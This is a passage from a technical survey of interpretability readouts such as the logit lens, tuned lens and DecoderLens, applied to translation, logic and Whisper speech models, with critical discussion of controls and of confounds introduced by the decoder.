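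The additive model explains this result. Both words contain the same language part, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. If the concept parts are far apart, their difference also outweighs the remainders, and the direction looks consistent even when the concepts are unrelated. After adjustment for distance, related pairs scored 0.012 above the expected value and unrelated pairs 0.025 below it. The difference is statistically significant but much less impressive than the original 0.84.

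The remainders also have some structure. For related concepts, their average similarity was 0.17 in the English sentence and 0.23 for words alone, compared with about 0 for unrelated pairs. So a language tends to shift "man" and "woman" in similar ways. One fixed vector per language does not describe this interaction between meaning and language.

### From geometry to translation

No independent replication of the study seems to have appeared. The closest comparison is *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026), which tested the same 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 and seven other models on translated text pairs, 200 each for English–French, English–German and English–Hindi. For each language, it described how the text vectors join into clusters as the allowed distance between them increases, then compared the descriptions.

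Models designed to produce text embeddings generally matched the two languages better than generative models such as NLLB-200, although the ranking varied by language pair. The method does not depend on where a language's vectors lie, so a constant offset shared by all of a language's vectors would not affect it. But it also does not use the pairing of the texts, so shuffling the translations would leave the cluster description unchanged. A good match therefore does not show that each text lies near its own translation. Ashoff and Rodu do not center the vectors by language or compare NLLB-200's layers, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Mathewson's.

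The NLLB-200 study also covers only single words and one relatively small model. Mathewson recommends testing larger versions (1.3 billion, 3.3 billion and 54.5 billion parameters) and using parallel sentences written entirely in each language. Sentences would be a harder test because their meaning also depends on word order and grammar, which matter little in a word list.

The study did not include an intervention, so it can't show whether the decoder uses the concept and language parts separately. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) copied hidden states between runs of Llama 2 7B, a decoder-only model, to test whether the concept and the output language could change independently. It concluded that the model has concept representations that do not depend on language.

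Interventions can also improve a score for the wrong reason. When Punglia and colleagues weakened language directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the best setting for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Removing just one direction instead raised that combined share from 62.6% to 64.2%. Changing the examples in the prompt to English or Chinese could produce similar gains in accuracy without intervening on the hidden states, but the share of answers in the requested language fell even further.

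In NLLB-200, a researcher could replace the French language component of the encoder's output with the Spanish one and leave the target language unchanged. If the translation stayed the same, the decoder would not depend much on that component. Replacing the concept component of "water" with that of "dog" should then change only the translated word. Random changes of the same size would provide a baseline for both tests.

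## Turning encoder and decoder layers into text

A readout turns an intermediate hidden state into text by passing it to the part of the model that normally produces the output. It needs no labels, and anyone can read the result. However, this part can produce plausible words even from a state unlike any it received in training, so some of the text may come from this part rather than from the state.

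### The logit lens on decoder layers

In 2020, a writer with the pseudonym nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output matrix to the hidden states of its earlier layers as well as its last. The method is called the logit lens, after the logits, which are the scores of the vocabulary tokens before the softmax. It normalizes the hidden state as the model would after its last layer, multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$, and lists the tokens with the highest scores:

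$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(l)})=\text{LN}(h^{(l)})\,W_U$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compare this formula with what the full model computes. If $r^{(k)}$ is everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream and $L$ is the last layer, the model's own scores are

$$\text{LN}\!\left(h^{(l)}+\sum_{k=l+1}^{L}r^{(k)}\right)W_U$$

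The logit lens leaves out the sum, as if the remaining layers added nothing.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Paris" and "Rome", with the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the output matrix. Ignoring normalization, the hidden state (1, 2) gives Paris a score of 1 and Rome a score of 2, so Rome has a probability of 73%. If the next layer adds (3, 0), the state becomes (4, 2) and Paris has a probability of 88%.

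The usual display is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. Each cell shows the most probable token, and its shading shows the probability. In a decoder's grid, each cell shows a prediction of the next token, so the column for "the" shows each layer's top candidate for the token after "the".

Other displays follow one word through the layers. Alammar (2021), in *Finding the Words to Say*, used the open-source tool Ecco to plot the ranks of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The first five layers of a six-layer model ranked the incorrect "is" above "are", and only the last layer reversed the order. Alammar points out that the last layer might do this alone or might complete a computation that spans several layers. The readout can't distinguish these possibilities because it shows only when a word becomes readable, not where the model computes it.

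The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable on several later models. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when extended to run the model's last layer as well. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

The lens also systematically favors some tokens. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many positions and calculated the KL divergence from the average final predictions. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore gain probability from layer to layer because the bias is fading, whatever the input.

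### The tuned lens

To correct these problems, Belrose and colleagues trained a small translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h^{(l)})=\text{LN}(A_l h^{(l)}+b_l)\,W_U$$

The matrix can undo representational drift. In the earlier example of the past-tense mark, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would make the mark readable again. The vector can supply what the later layers add on average.

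Training minimizes the KL divergence between the model's final predictions and the lens's predictions, while the model stays fixed. Each translator starts as the identity, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, and is trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For a model as wide as NLLB-200, a translator would have about 1.05 million parameters per layer, compared with 262 million for a separate output matrix.

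On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better. Translators usually worked on neighboring layers too, though somewhat less well. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B performed nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, as translators trained on Vicuna itself.

However, the translator is trained to predict the final answer. If a model's middle layers rank Rome highest and later layers rank Paris highest, the translator may learn to convert the earlier state into Paris, which hides the change. When a state contains little information about the next word, $b_l$ can still supply common words. The tuned lens is therefore better for estimating what can be predicted about the output from an early layer than for showing an intermediate guess.

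Neither lens shows that the model uses the information the lens displays. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens fundamentally correlational for this reason. To address this problem for the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues identified the directions in the model's hidden states that most affected the lens's predictions, then removed them. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

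Information can also affect the output without being readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. Some of these vectors steered the model even though the logit lens could not decode them. A simplified tuned lens slightly reduced readability in four of six models. This lens could not rotate the vectors, which weakens the negative result because it may miss information that has only changed direction. The paper, however, considers the result strong because of that same restriction.

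Trained lenses can also require many parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calculates that using a full matrix for each of the many points worth reading, including the outputs of attention and feed-forward steps, would give the lenses nearly half as many parameters as the model. It proposes smaller translators that share one design across these components.

### Why the encoder needs another method

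Neither lens works on encoder states, because no residual stream connects them to the output matrix. Standard training doesn't require the encoder state for "day" to resemble any word's entry in that matrix. Encoder states can even be the wrong size to multiply by the matrix. In a logic model described below, they have 128 numbers, while the decoder's have 64.

The positions don't match either, because each encoder state belongs to a source token, which may correspond to one word of the translation, several words or none.

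In *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020) trained a 512-by-512 matrix for each layer of a six-layer English-German model. Each matrix connects that layer's hidden states to the model's fixed output matrix. This method resembles a tuned lens, but they trained the matrices to match the human translation instead of the model's own prediction.

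To match English states with German words, they used the cross-attention weights of the trained decoder. It had 48 attention heads, whose weights they combined into one alignment matrix $A$ in proportions learned during training. If $E$ contains the encoder states, the states in German order are

$$T_E=A^{T}E$$

If the weight between "Hund" and "dog" is 0.9, the vector for "Hund" consists mostly of the encoder state for "dog". The probe then has to predict "Hund" from that vector.

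The table shows the percentage of correct words. The last column gives BLEU-1 scores for text read directly from the encoder states, without alignment or decoder layers. BLEU-1 measures how many single words match the human translation.

| Layer | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder alone (BLEU-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 40.7 | 13.7 | 33.1 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 20.5 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 26.1 | 41.0 |
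| 3 | 45.5 | 34.1 | 43.3 |
| 4 | 47.1 | 55.0 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 66.1 | 48.1 |
| 6 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 48.6 |

The full model scored 62.0 on BLEU-1 and 33.26 on ordinary BLEU, while the top encoder layer scored only 13.45 on ordinary BLEU. Word order explains much of the difference in ordinary BLEU, because the text read from the encoder keeps the English order. Czech to English followed the same pattern, with encoder accuracy rising from 41.9% to 49.4%.

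Xu and colleagues also ran the test on an encoder with random weights. It scored 23.7% at both the embeddings and the top layer, so the alignment and the trained matrix account for almost half of the 49.2%. In the trained encoder, the embeddings scored 17 points above this control and the top layer scored almost 26 points above it. Most of the gain was therefore present before the first encoder layer, perhaps because many English words have one usual German translation.

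The encoder and decoder columns measure different tasks. The encoder probe receives English states already aligned with the word it must predict, while the probe at the decoder's embeddings receives only the previous German word and must predict the next one. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the lower decoder layers scored so much worse than the encoder, but the comparison doesn't show that those layers do little.

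Comparisons within the decoder are fairer. Bypassing cross-attention reduced accuracy most at layer 4, by 19.7 points, and by only 1.8 points at layer 6. The source sentence seems to matter most in the middle of the decoder, though a probe on one layer can't show what later layers would do with the same information.

Based on these results, Xu and colleagues built models with more encoder layers and fewer decoder layers. One with 18 encoder and 4 decoder layers scored 1.42 BLEU points higher than the standard model and ran 1.4 times as fast. The higher score fits the idea that encoders do part of the translating, but the model had 22 layers instead of 12, so the extra depth may explain the gain.

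### DecoderLens

The DecoderLens method of Langedijk and colleagues avoids training by using the whole decoder to read the encoder. It works as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the input and stop after layer $i$.
2. Apply the normalization that normally follows the last encoder layer.
3. Give the result to the decoder in place of the usual encoder output. Every cross-attention step now computes its keys and values from layer $i$.
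4. Let the decoder write a complete output with its usual search procedure.
5. Repeat this for every encoder layer and compare the outputs.

If $f$ is the normalization, the output for input $x$ is

$$\text{DecoderLens}(x,i)=\text{Dec}\big(f(\text{Enc}(x)_i)\big)$$

At the last layer, this method produces the model's ordinary output. Earlier layers also yield complete sentences rather than one word per position, so a reader can see mistakes in meaning and grammar. The decoder must run separately for each layer.

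*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) uses a related method on Huginn, a language model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly. Its "Coda Lens" passes an intermediate state through the model's two final Transformer blocks before applying the output matrix. Both methods process the state more than the logit lens does. This can make the state more readable, but it also gives the layers used to decode it more influence on the text.

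### Capitals in Flan-T5

Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Flan-T5, from 0.78 to 11.3 billion parameters, for the capitals of all 193 United Nations member states. For "What is the capital of Colombia?", the middle-sized model gave these answers:

| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
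| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

In the Colombia example, the correct answer appears at layer 12, disappears, and returns at the top layer. More generally, all three models answered more questions correctly from some middle layer than from the top layer when the prompt used ordinary capitalization, but the top layer was always best when the prompt was in lowercase.

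Langedijk and colleagues suggest that tokenization causes the difference. In lowercase, 188 of the 193 country names split into several tokens, compared with 87 when capitalized. The encoder may need more layers to combine these tokens before the model can find the capital city. This explanation is plausible but untested. Comparing split and unsplit names within the capitalized prompts would be a simple first test.

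The decoder learned to read the top layer, so a mismatch in format should make the other layers perform worse. The middle layers' advantage is therefore less likely to be an artifact than a poor result would be. Some of the difference could still come from spelling and phrasing, since the evaluation required a full string match.

The result also doesn't prove that the encoder's middle layers contain the capitals. The decoder's own parameters may store the fact that Bogotá is Colombia's capital. Given layer 3's output, the decoder could already reproduce the country's name, but it only repeated the question. By layer 12, the encoder might have retrieved the capital, or it might only have encoded that the text was a question to answer. DecoderLens can't distinguish these possibilities, because the decoder would produce the same sentence in either case.

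The three models also differed in their early outputs. In the smallest model, many consecutive layers repeated the question. The largest repeated it less and produced correct answers much earlier for the capitalized prompts.

### Logical formulas

For a more controlled test, Langedijk and colleagues trained small models to find variable values that make a logical formula true. Each model had six encoder and six decoder layers and was trained on 800,000 random formulas with up to five variables. For the formula "not $a$, and $b$", a correct output is "a 0 b 1", where 0 means false and 1 means true. An output may leave out a variable whose value doesn't matter. The models solved 93% of new formulas.

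Each of the five variables can be true, false or absent, which gives $3^5-1=242$ possible outputs, excluding the empty one. On average, 29% of these satisfy a formula, so the chance level is 29%. The embeddings and the first two encoder layers scored below this, even though nearly all their wrong outputs had the correct format. Many of those outputs included variables that were not in the formula.

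From layer 3 onward, the irrelevant variables largely disappeared and accuracy rose well above chance. Layer 3 could already solve simple conjunctions such as "$a$ and not $b$ and $c$ and not $d$", where each variable's value can be read off separately, but it failed on formulas with XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true.

Its errors on XOR had a pattern. For "not $d$ XOR not $a$", the output at layer 3 was "a 0 b 0 d 0". This is wrong because setting $a$ and $d$ to false makes both parts true, which makes the formula false. At layer 4, the output became "a 0 d 1", which is correct. Layer 3 had treated each variable separately, making it false if it had a "not" and true otherwise, which Langedijk and colleagues call a local solution.

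In formulas that combine two XOR parts, layer 3 gave a local solution to at least one part in 87% of cases and to both in 53%. Assigning random values to four different variables would give about 44% and 6%, so the local solutions are much too common to be chance. Layer 4 improved most on the harder formulas, but still had trouble when one XOR contained another.

The last two layers often shortened solutions that were already correct. About 20% of their outputs were the previous layer's output with some variables removed. In 2.6% of cases, layer 5 gave a correct answer and layer 6 did not, which resembles the lost answers in Flan-T5 but on a much smaller scale.

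This is the most convincing of the text experiments because the task has a chance level and the wrong answers follow a checkable rule. It shows what the decoder can extract from each layer, but it doesn't identify the attention heads or feed-forward steps that let the variables interact.

### Translations from NLLB-200

Langedijk and colleagues also applied the method to the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200. They translated 1,012 sentences between English and five other languages. Italian, French and Dutch were the high-resource languages, meaning those with plenty of training data, and Xhosa and Zulu were the low-resource ones.

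One English sentence was "In late 2017, Siminoff appeared on shopping television channel QVC." The French outputs, translated back into English, developed as follows:

| Encoder layer | Output in English translation |
|---|---|
| 1 | In television, it is possible to take a break in the conversation. |
| 4 | In 2017, the television channel of television was put up for sale. |
| 5 | In 2017, Siminoff appeared on the television channel QVC. |
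| 7 | In 2017, Siminoff appeared on the shopping television channel QVC. |
| 11 and 12 | At the end of 2017, Siminoff appeared on the shopping television channel QVC. |

The output at layer 1 is a grammatical sentence, but it shares only "television" with the source. The output at layer 4 seems to mistranslate "shopping television channel" as a channel for sale. The name appears at layer 5, and smaller details appear in later layers. Langedijk and colleagues found similar stages when they read 50 translations.

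A French sentence about more than four million people who went to Rome for a burial shows another kind of error. The English output had "4 people" at layer 1 and "4 000 people" at layer 2. At layers 4 and 5, the people had come for the "entertainment", apparently because that word looks like "enterrement", the French word for burial. The funeral and the correct number first appeared at layer 6.

In all translation directions, outputs from the first half of the encoder repeated words far more often than human translations. Repetition fell to a normal level around the middle of the encoder, where quality also improved most. Langedijk and colleagues infer that the early layers mainly model which words tend to occur together. But a decoder might also repeat words because it can't interpret its input, so the repetition may reveal little about the early layers.

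For the high-resource languages, they also compared the grammatical structure of the outputs with that of the source, using only layers with a BLEU score above 10. The outputs reordered the source less than human translations did. They see this as another sign of local processing, consistent with the logic experiment, but the model's ordinary translations also follow the source order closely.

Quality rose quickly halfway through the encoder except when the model translated into Xhosa or Zulu. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that only the final encoder layers handle harder tasks such as low-resource translation. This doesn't follow for translations from English, because the NLLB-200 encoder produces the same hidden states whatever the target language. If the decoder can turn those states into good French but not good Zulu, the difference must come from the decoder.

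Langedijk and colleagues partly acknowledge this, suggesting that the Xhosa and Zulu outputs may be poor because the decoder behaves unpredictably when it receives unfamiliar states. The same comparison shows why a DecoderLens curve describes an encoder layer and a decoder together.

### How much of the text comes from the decoder?

Fluent text decoded from a layer is not evidence that the layer contains what the text describes, because a decoder is also a language model and can produce well-formed output without useful input. When Langedijk and colleagues gave the logic decoder random noise, it still listed variables and truth values in the correct order. A translation decoder also tends to write grammatical sentences when it can use little of its input. One decoded layer 1 of a Dutch sentence about an animal's plumage into an English sentence about the Bible and the dead.

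An empty output is not evidence that information is missing, either. For the plumage sentence, the published outputs mention scientists and a carotenoid at layer 4, nothing at layer 5, and scientists and a carotenoid color again at layer 6. The encoder is unlikely to have lost this content for just one layer, given the residual stream. The decoder probably could not use layer 5's version of it.

Specific details are much better evidence than common phrases such as "according to the." A decoder could hardly produce "Siminoff" or "QVC" from the patterns of French alone, so their appearance at layer 5 shows that information about them had reached the decoder.

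A researcher could estimate how much the decoder achieves through general knowledge of the language by giving it layer-5 states from a different sentence and scoring the output against the original reference. Random noise with the same mean and variance as the real states would be a useful second control. Only the gain in score over these controls would reflect information from the layer.

Langedijk and colleagues acknowledge that representational drift can cause invented or empty outputs. They present DecoderLens as a source of hypotheses and recommend combining it with other methods. They also argue that a complete decoder may handle unfamiliar states better than the single matrix used in the logit lens. That may be true, but a decoder that handles them well can also produce plausible sentences from them, which makes the drift harder to notice.

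They mention tuning as a possible remedy but did not test it. By analogy with the tuned lens, one could train a translator for encoder layer $i$ to minimize

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\Big(P(y_t\mid y_{<t},H^{(n)})\,\Big\Vert\,P(y_t\mid y_{<t},A_iH^{(i)}+b_i)\Big)$$

where $H^{(i)}$ contains the hidden states of layer $i$ and $n$ is the last encoder layer. The decoder would stay fixed. If early layers then produced accurate translations, the original failures would mostly have been a matter of format. If they still failed, the information would more likely be absent or would require more than a linear transformation. The translator could also learn some of the work that the later layers do, so it would need tests on new sentences and on states from an untrained encoder.

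### Later uses and related methods

Most work after DecoderLens has been on speech. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) applies the method to speech encoders and uses early exit from the encoder for low-resource languages.

*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) tried a similar readout on two speech recognizers. In both, the fixed output stage produced usable text only from the final encoder layer. One was an RNN-T, which combines each encoder state with a summary of the text written so far. Its early layers mostly produced nothing, and the later ones before the last produced repetitive text. In NLLB-200, by contrast, layer 5 could already yield an almost complete translation. Intermediate layers are therefore readable in some encoders but not all.

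As a control that other readout studies could adopt, the researchers also passed the RNN-T's ordinary final encoder output through the software they used for substitution. The word error rate rose from 7.28% to 9.69% on 80 clean recordings and from 15.18% to 26.89% on recordings with echo. The layer had not been changed, so the readout procedure itself caused the extra errors. For DecoderLens, the equivalent check is that the last layer reproduces the model's normal output exactly.

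*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) turns intermediate states from an image generator's text encoder into images rather than text. It applies the encoder's final normalization to these states, then runs the generator on them. Simple scenes became recognizable in earlier layers than scenes with several objects, and familiar concepts earlier than rare ones. An image generator can produce a realistic image from a poor description, so the earlier caution about fluent sentences also applies here.

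### Tools for exploring readouts

Recent tools let users change hidden states as well as read them. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents a grid with layers as rows and token positions as columns. Users can display the hidden state or only what attention or the feed-forward step added to it. The tool is for language models that predict the next token, so it doesn't cover encoders.

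In models such as Mistral and Llama, the input embeddings and the output matrix differ. Early layers are easier to read with the former and later layers with the latter, so InTraVisTo gradually shifts from one to the other. At layer $l$ of $L$, it uses

$$W^{(l)}=\left(1-\frac{l}{L}\right)W_{\text{in}}^{T}+\frac{l}{L}\,W_{\text{out}}$$

This requires no training, but it assumes the shift is steady, so a smooth change from input words to output words in the grid may partly come from the formula.

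Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on Mistral 7B, which they asked to reverse the digits of 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. Where the error occurred, the grid showed an 8 in the feed-forward output of the fourth-to-last layer, but the total still gave 3. A flow diagram put that feed-forward step's contribution at 1.7%, compared with at least 1.8% for others at the same layer, a difference too small to be much evidence of a fault.

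The tool can also replace one word's direction in a hidden state with another's:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+(h\cdot e_{\text{old}})(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})$$

If $h$ is (3, 1), the old direction is (1, 0) and the new direction is (0, 1), then the result is (0, 4). When Brunello and colleagues replaced 3 with 8 in this way, the model wrote 432348313. The two digits were now in the right order, but an extra 3 followed. The edit shows that the position affects the answer, but not that the weak 8 in the feed-forward output explains the original error, since adding enough of any digit's direction might make the model write that digit. Brunello and colleagues report no test with users.

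*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar interface for people without a technical background, which the researchers did test. It shows the logit lens as a grid and lets users drag a hidden state from one prompt to another. In the main example, Llama-3.1-70B completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In a second prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at "Tower". When the user drags that state onto the last token of "Colosseum", the model writes "Paris" instead of "Rome".

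This combination lets the user test whether a state affects the output, which a plain readout cannot show. The test covers one layer, one position and one pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues chose the plain logit lens over trained versions because it works on any model the service offers and uses only steps that the model itself performs.

They first held a workshop with 13 philosophy students. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked highly in several layers, but the last layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was interested but unsure how to draw general conclusions from this result. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heat maps, and several asked for a more direct way to see the words.

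In the main study, 32 non-experts used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the architecture. Afterwards, the PatchLens group correctly answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions about language models, and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (PatchLens minus Transformer Explainer) ran from −2.78 to 0.34, so it is unclear which tool taught more, though a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

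However, 21 of the 32 people in the PatchLens group wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 instead of 8. Both tools scored below the usual benchmark for usability.

PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 compared with 3.30 out of 5), although they answered fewer questions correctly. Lincroft and colleagues treat this as a descriptive pattern, and the difference in ratings could easily be chance. The questionnaire covered how language models work, not how to interpret a readout, so it would still be worth testing directly whether readable words make people too confident about what a layer contains.

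## Several methods applied to one speech recognizer

Researchers have applied readouts, probes and interventions to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, so readers can compare these kinds of evidence within one family of models. Whisper transcribes speech in many languages and can translate it into English. The small version has 12 encoder layers of width 768, the medium version has 24 layers, and large-v3 has 32 layers of width 1,280. Each model's decoder has as many layers as its encoder.

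Whisper pads or cuts each recording to 30 seconds and divides it into 1,500 slices, so every encoder layer of large-v3 produces 1,500 hidden states. A five-second sentence fills only 250 of them, and the rest represent added silence.

### Readouts from Whisper-medium

Langedijk and colleagues applied DecoderLens, which stops the encoder early and lets the decoder write from that layer, to Whisper-medium. They used 100 recordings in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese, Arabic and Turkish. For one English recording, the outputs included these:

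| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | (empty) |
| 8 | of the world |
| 9 and 11 | tornado |
| 10 | i am going to talk about the new technology that we have |
| 14 | tony i am glad you are here |
| 15–19 | turning off gadgets that are not news can save a lot of energy |
| 21–24 | turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy |

At layer 20, the decoder produced "not used" instead of "not news". "Tornado", "tony" and "turning" all begin with the same consonant, so layers 9 to 14 may already have contained some information about the first sound, though this could be a coincidence in a single example.

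To score the outputs, Langedijk and colleagues used the word error rate, which counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words ($S$, $D$ and $I$) and divides by the number of words $N$ in the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

An empty output scores exactly 100%, and a long unrelated one can score higher. The outputs at layers 15 and 20 both contain two errors in 14 words, or 14%, so the score does not reflect the improvement from "not news" at layer 15 to "not used" at layer 20, which keeps the meaning.

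For most recordings in all nine languages, the output progressed in the same way, from empty to unrelated words to a usable transcript. The smaller models showed the same pattern, except that the early layers of Whisper-small produced single unrelated words instead of nothing.

The error rate fell at later encoder layers when the decoder translated than when it transcribed. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the encoder makes the information for transcription available earlier than the information for translation. But only Whisper's decoder is told whether to transcribe or translate, so the encoder states are the same for both tasks. The decoder may need cleaner input to translate than to transcribe. Word error rate also penalizes a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

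### Readouts from Whisper-large-v3

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) obtained a very different result with large-v3. They modeled their method, Encoder Lens, on Diffusion Lens, but its steps are the same as those of DecoderLens. They ran it on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

Up to layer 22, the output was mostly empty or a single punctuation mark. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes produced fluent phrases that began like the recording and then diverged from it. In one recording, the speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and goes on to describe an agitating day, but the output from layer 26 was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom."

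From layer 27, the decoder began to repeat itself. Layer 30 was the worst affected, and about 60% of the recordings showed such loops. Only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts.

Some of the wrong outputs still contain recognizable parts of the recording. In one English example, the speaker begins with "They worry me terribly" and later says "I'd like to see what this lovely furniture looks like". Layer 26 gave "I'd like to see what this looks like", which comes from the middle of the sentence, while layer 30 kept repeating "They worry me". Layer 26 had evidently passed on words that were missing from layer 30's output.

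A Chinese example shows a similar mixture. The sentence begins with the syllables *zài jiā*, and layer 24 produced *zài Jiānádà* ("in Canada"). The speaker soon mentions first- and second-tier markets, a term that starts with "one two" in Chinese. Layer 30 produced the correct opening, followed by the numbers one to eight. The decoder seems to have recognized a few sounds from the audio and continued them with a common sequence.

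### Why the two readouts differ

The example sentence became mostly readable at layer 15 of 24 in the medium encoder, 63% of the way up. In large-v3, correct text appeared at layer 31 of 32, 97% of the way up. The decoder probably accounts for at least part of this gap.

The best evidence for that comes from a second model in the same study, Qwen2-Audio. It combines the large-v3 encoder, which Glazer and colleagues describe as frozen, with a language model of about 7 billion parameters as the decoder. They report that its last five encoder layers reliably gave accurate transcripts. If the encoder really is unchanged, layers 28 to 30 contain much of what the speaker said, but Whisper's own decoder can't use it.

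"Reliably" may be too strong, because in the published Spanish example only the last three layers came close to the spoken words. The recording begins "Todo el día", and earlier layers gave "todd elmore" and "tudor eliot", which sound similar but are not Spanish.

Qwen2-Audio also shows how much a decoder can add to a readout. The sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in the readouts of 390 of the 400 recordings, regardless of language. Glazer and colleagues suspect that it comes from a well-known collection of emotional speech in the training data. Readouts containing this sentence reflect the decoder's training and provide almost no information about the encoder layer.

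The empty outputs may have a similar explanation. Whisper's decoder learned to write nothing for silent recordings, so if it treats early hidden states as silence, its training would lead it to produce an empty output, however much information the layer contains. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes a further filter in Whisper's software, which discards a segment if the model's probability of no speech is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1.

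Other work suggests that the top layers of the large encoders change the representation considerably. In *Behind the Scenes*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize four emotions from the top of a frozen Whisper encoder, then applied it to earlier layers. In large-v2, the classifier's predictions from these layers were closest to its final ones near layer 27 and moved away again near the top. The difference must be zero at the final prediction, so the predictions must move away before that point. This analysis used only 100 recordings.

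Their main comparison, with ten rounds of training and testing, supports the same conclusion. Averaged across emotions, the classifier recognized 64% of examples with the frozen medium encoder, 58% with large-v2 and 43% with large-v3, where guessing would give 25%. After they trained small additional matrices in the attention steps of large-v3, its figure rose to 77%. The top layer of large-v3 may therefore be so specialized for Whisper's own decoder that it works less well for other uses. If so, layers just below the top would also be in the wrong format for that decoder.

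*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) also found a change late in Whisper's encoder. The statistical effect of a phrase's frequency stayed negative through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply in the final third of the encoder and ended near zero. In the decoder, the effect became strongly negative by the middle layers and remained so.

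The two readout studies differ in other ways too. Langedijk and colleagues used single sentences and warned that their results might not hold for larger models. Glazer and colleagues took many of their recordings from audiobooks, and long passages give a decoder more chances to get stuck in a loop. Large-v3 is also a later release with different training data. Running both models on the same recordings with the same search procedure would remove some of these differences.

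### What probes find in the same encoder

Glazer and colleagues also trained probes on the large-v3 encoder. They averaged each layer's states over time and tested for four properties.

For the first, the speaker's gender, accuracy rose from 55.5% at layer 0 to 94.6% at layer 25. Qwen2-Audio was right only 87.8% of the time when asked the same question in words, so more information about gender was available from the encoder than from the model's answers.

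The second was whether a recording came from the "clean" or the "other" part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The probe reached 90.0% at layer 27. Glazer and colleagues interpret this as detecting noise, but LibriSpeech's creators sorted speakers by how well an older recognizer transcribed them, so the probe may also have picked up accents or unclear speech.

For the third, the probe had to distinguish New Zealand, Welsh, South African and Indian accents. The main text gives a peak accuracy of 97.0% at layer 22, but a table in the appendix lists 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Neighboring layers in a residual stream share most of their content, so accuracy is unlikely to rise and fall that much within a few layers. The figures probably come from different tests. The main text mentions 337 test recordings, while the table's accuracies for individual accents are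 all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 recordings per accent. About 80% is the safer estimate of the probe's accuracy.

The last property was the category of a spoken word, such as fruit, clothing or country. A speech synthesizer read 50 words from each category in the same voice, and each probe classified words into one of two categories. Some pairs were already well separated in layers 18 to 21, and average accuracy reached 85.6% in the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

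The details of this experiment are inconsistent. The main text gives the number of category pairs as 66 and the appendix gives it as 47, but the 11 categories listed form 55. The appendix also gives the width of the hidden states as 768, which fits Whisper-small rather than large-v3. The trend may be sound, but someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

It is also unclear whether the probes detected meaning. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and many professions end in "-er", so sound alone could help. Countries had the highest average accuracy, at 91.2%, compared with 72.6% for clothing. Invented words with the same endings would be a useful control, because a probe that classified "Brelland" as a country would be relying on sound.

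Setting the probes beside the readouts shows how differently the two describe the same layers:

| Encoder layer | Text from Whisper's decoder | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly empty | Gender 55.5%, recording type 58.4% |
| 5 | Mostly empty | Accent 59.5% |
| 15 | Mostly empty | Accent 64.5% |
| 20 | Mostly empty, some unrelated phrases | Accent 79.0% |
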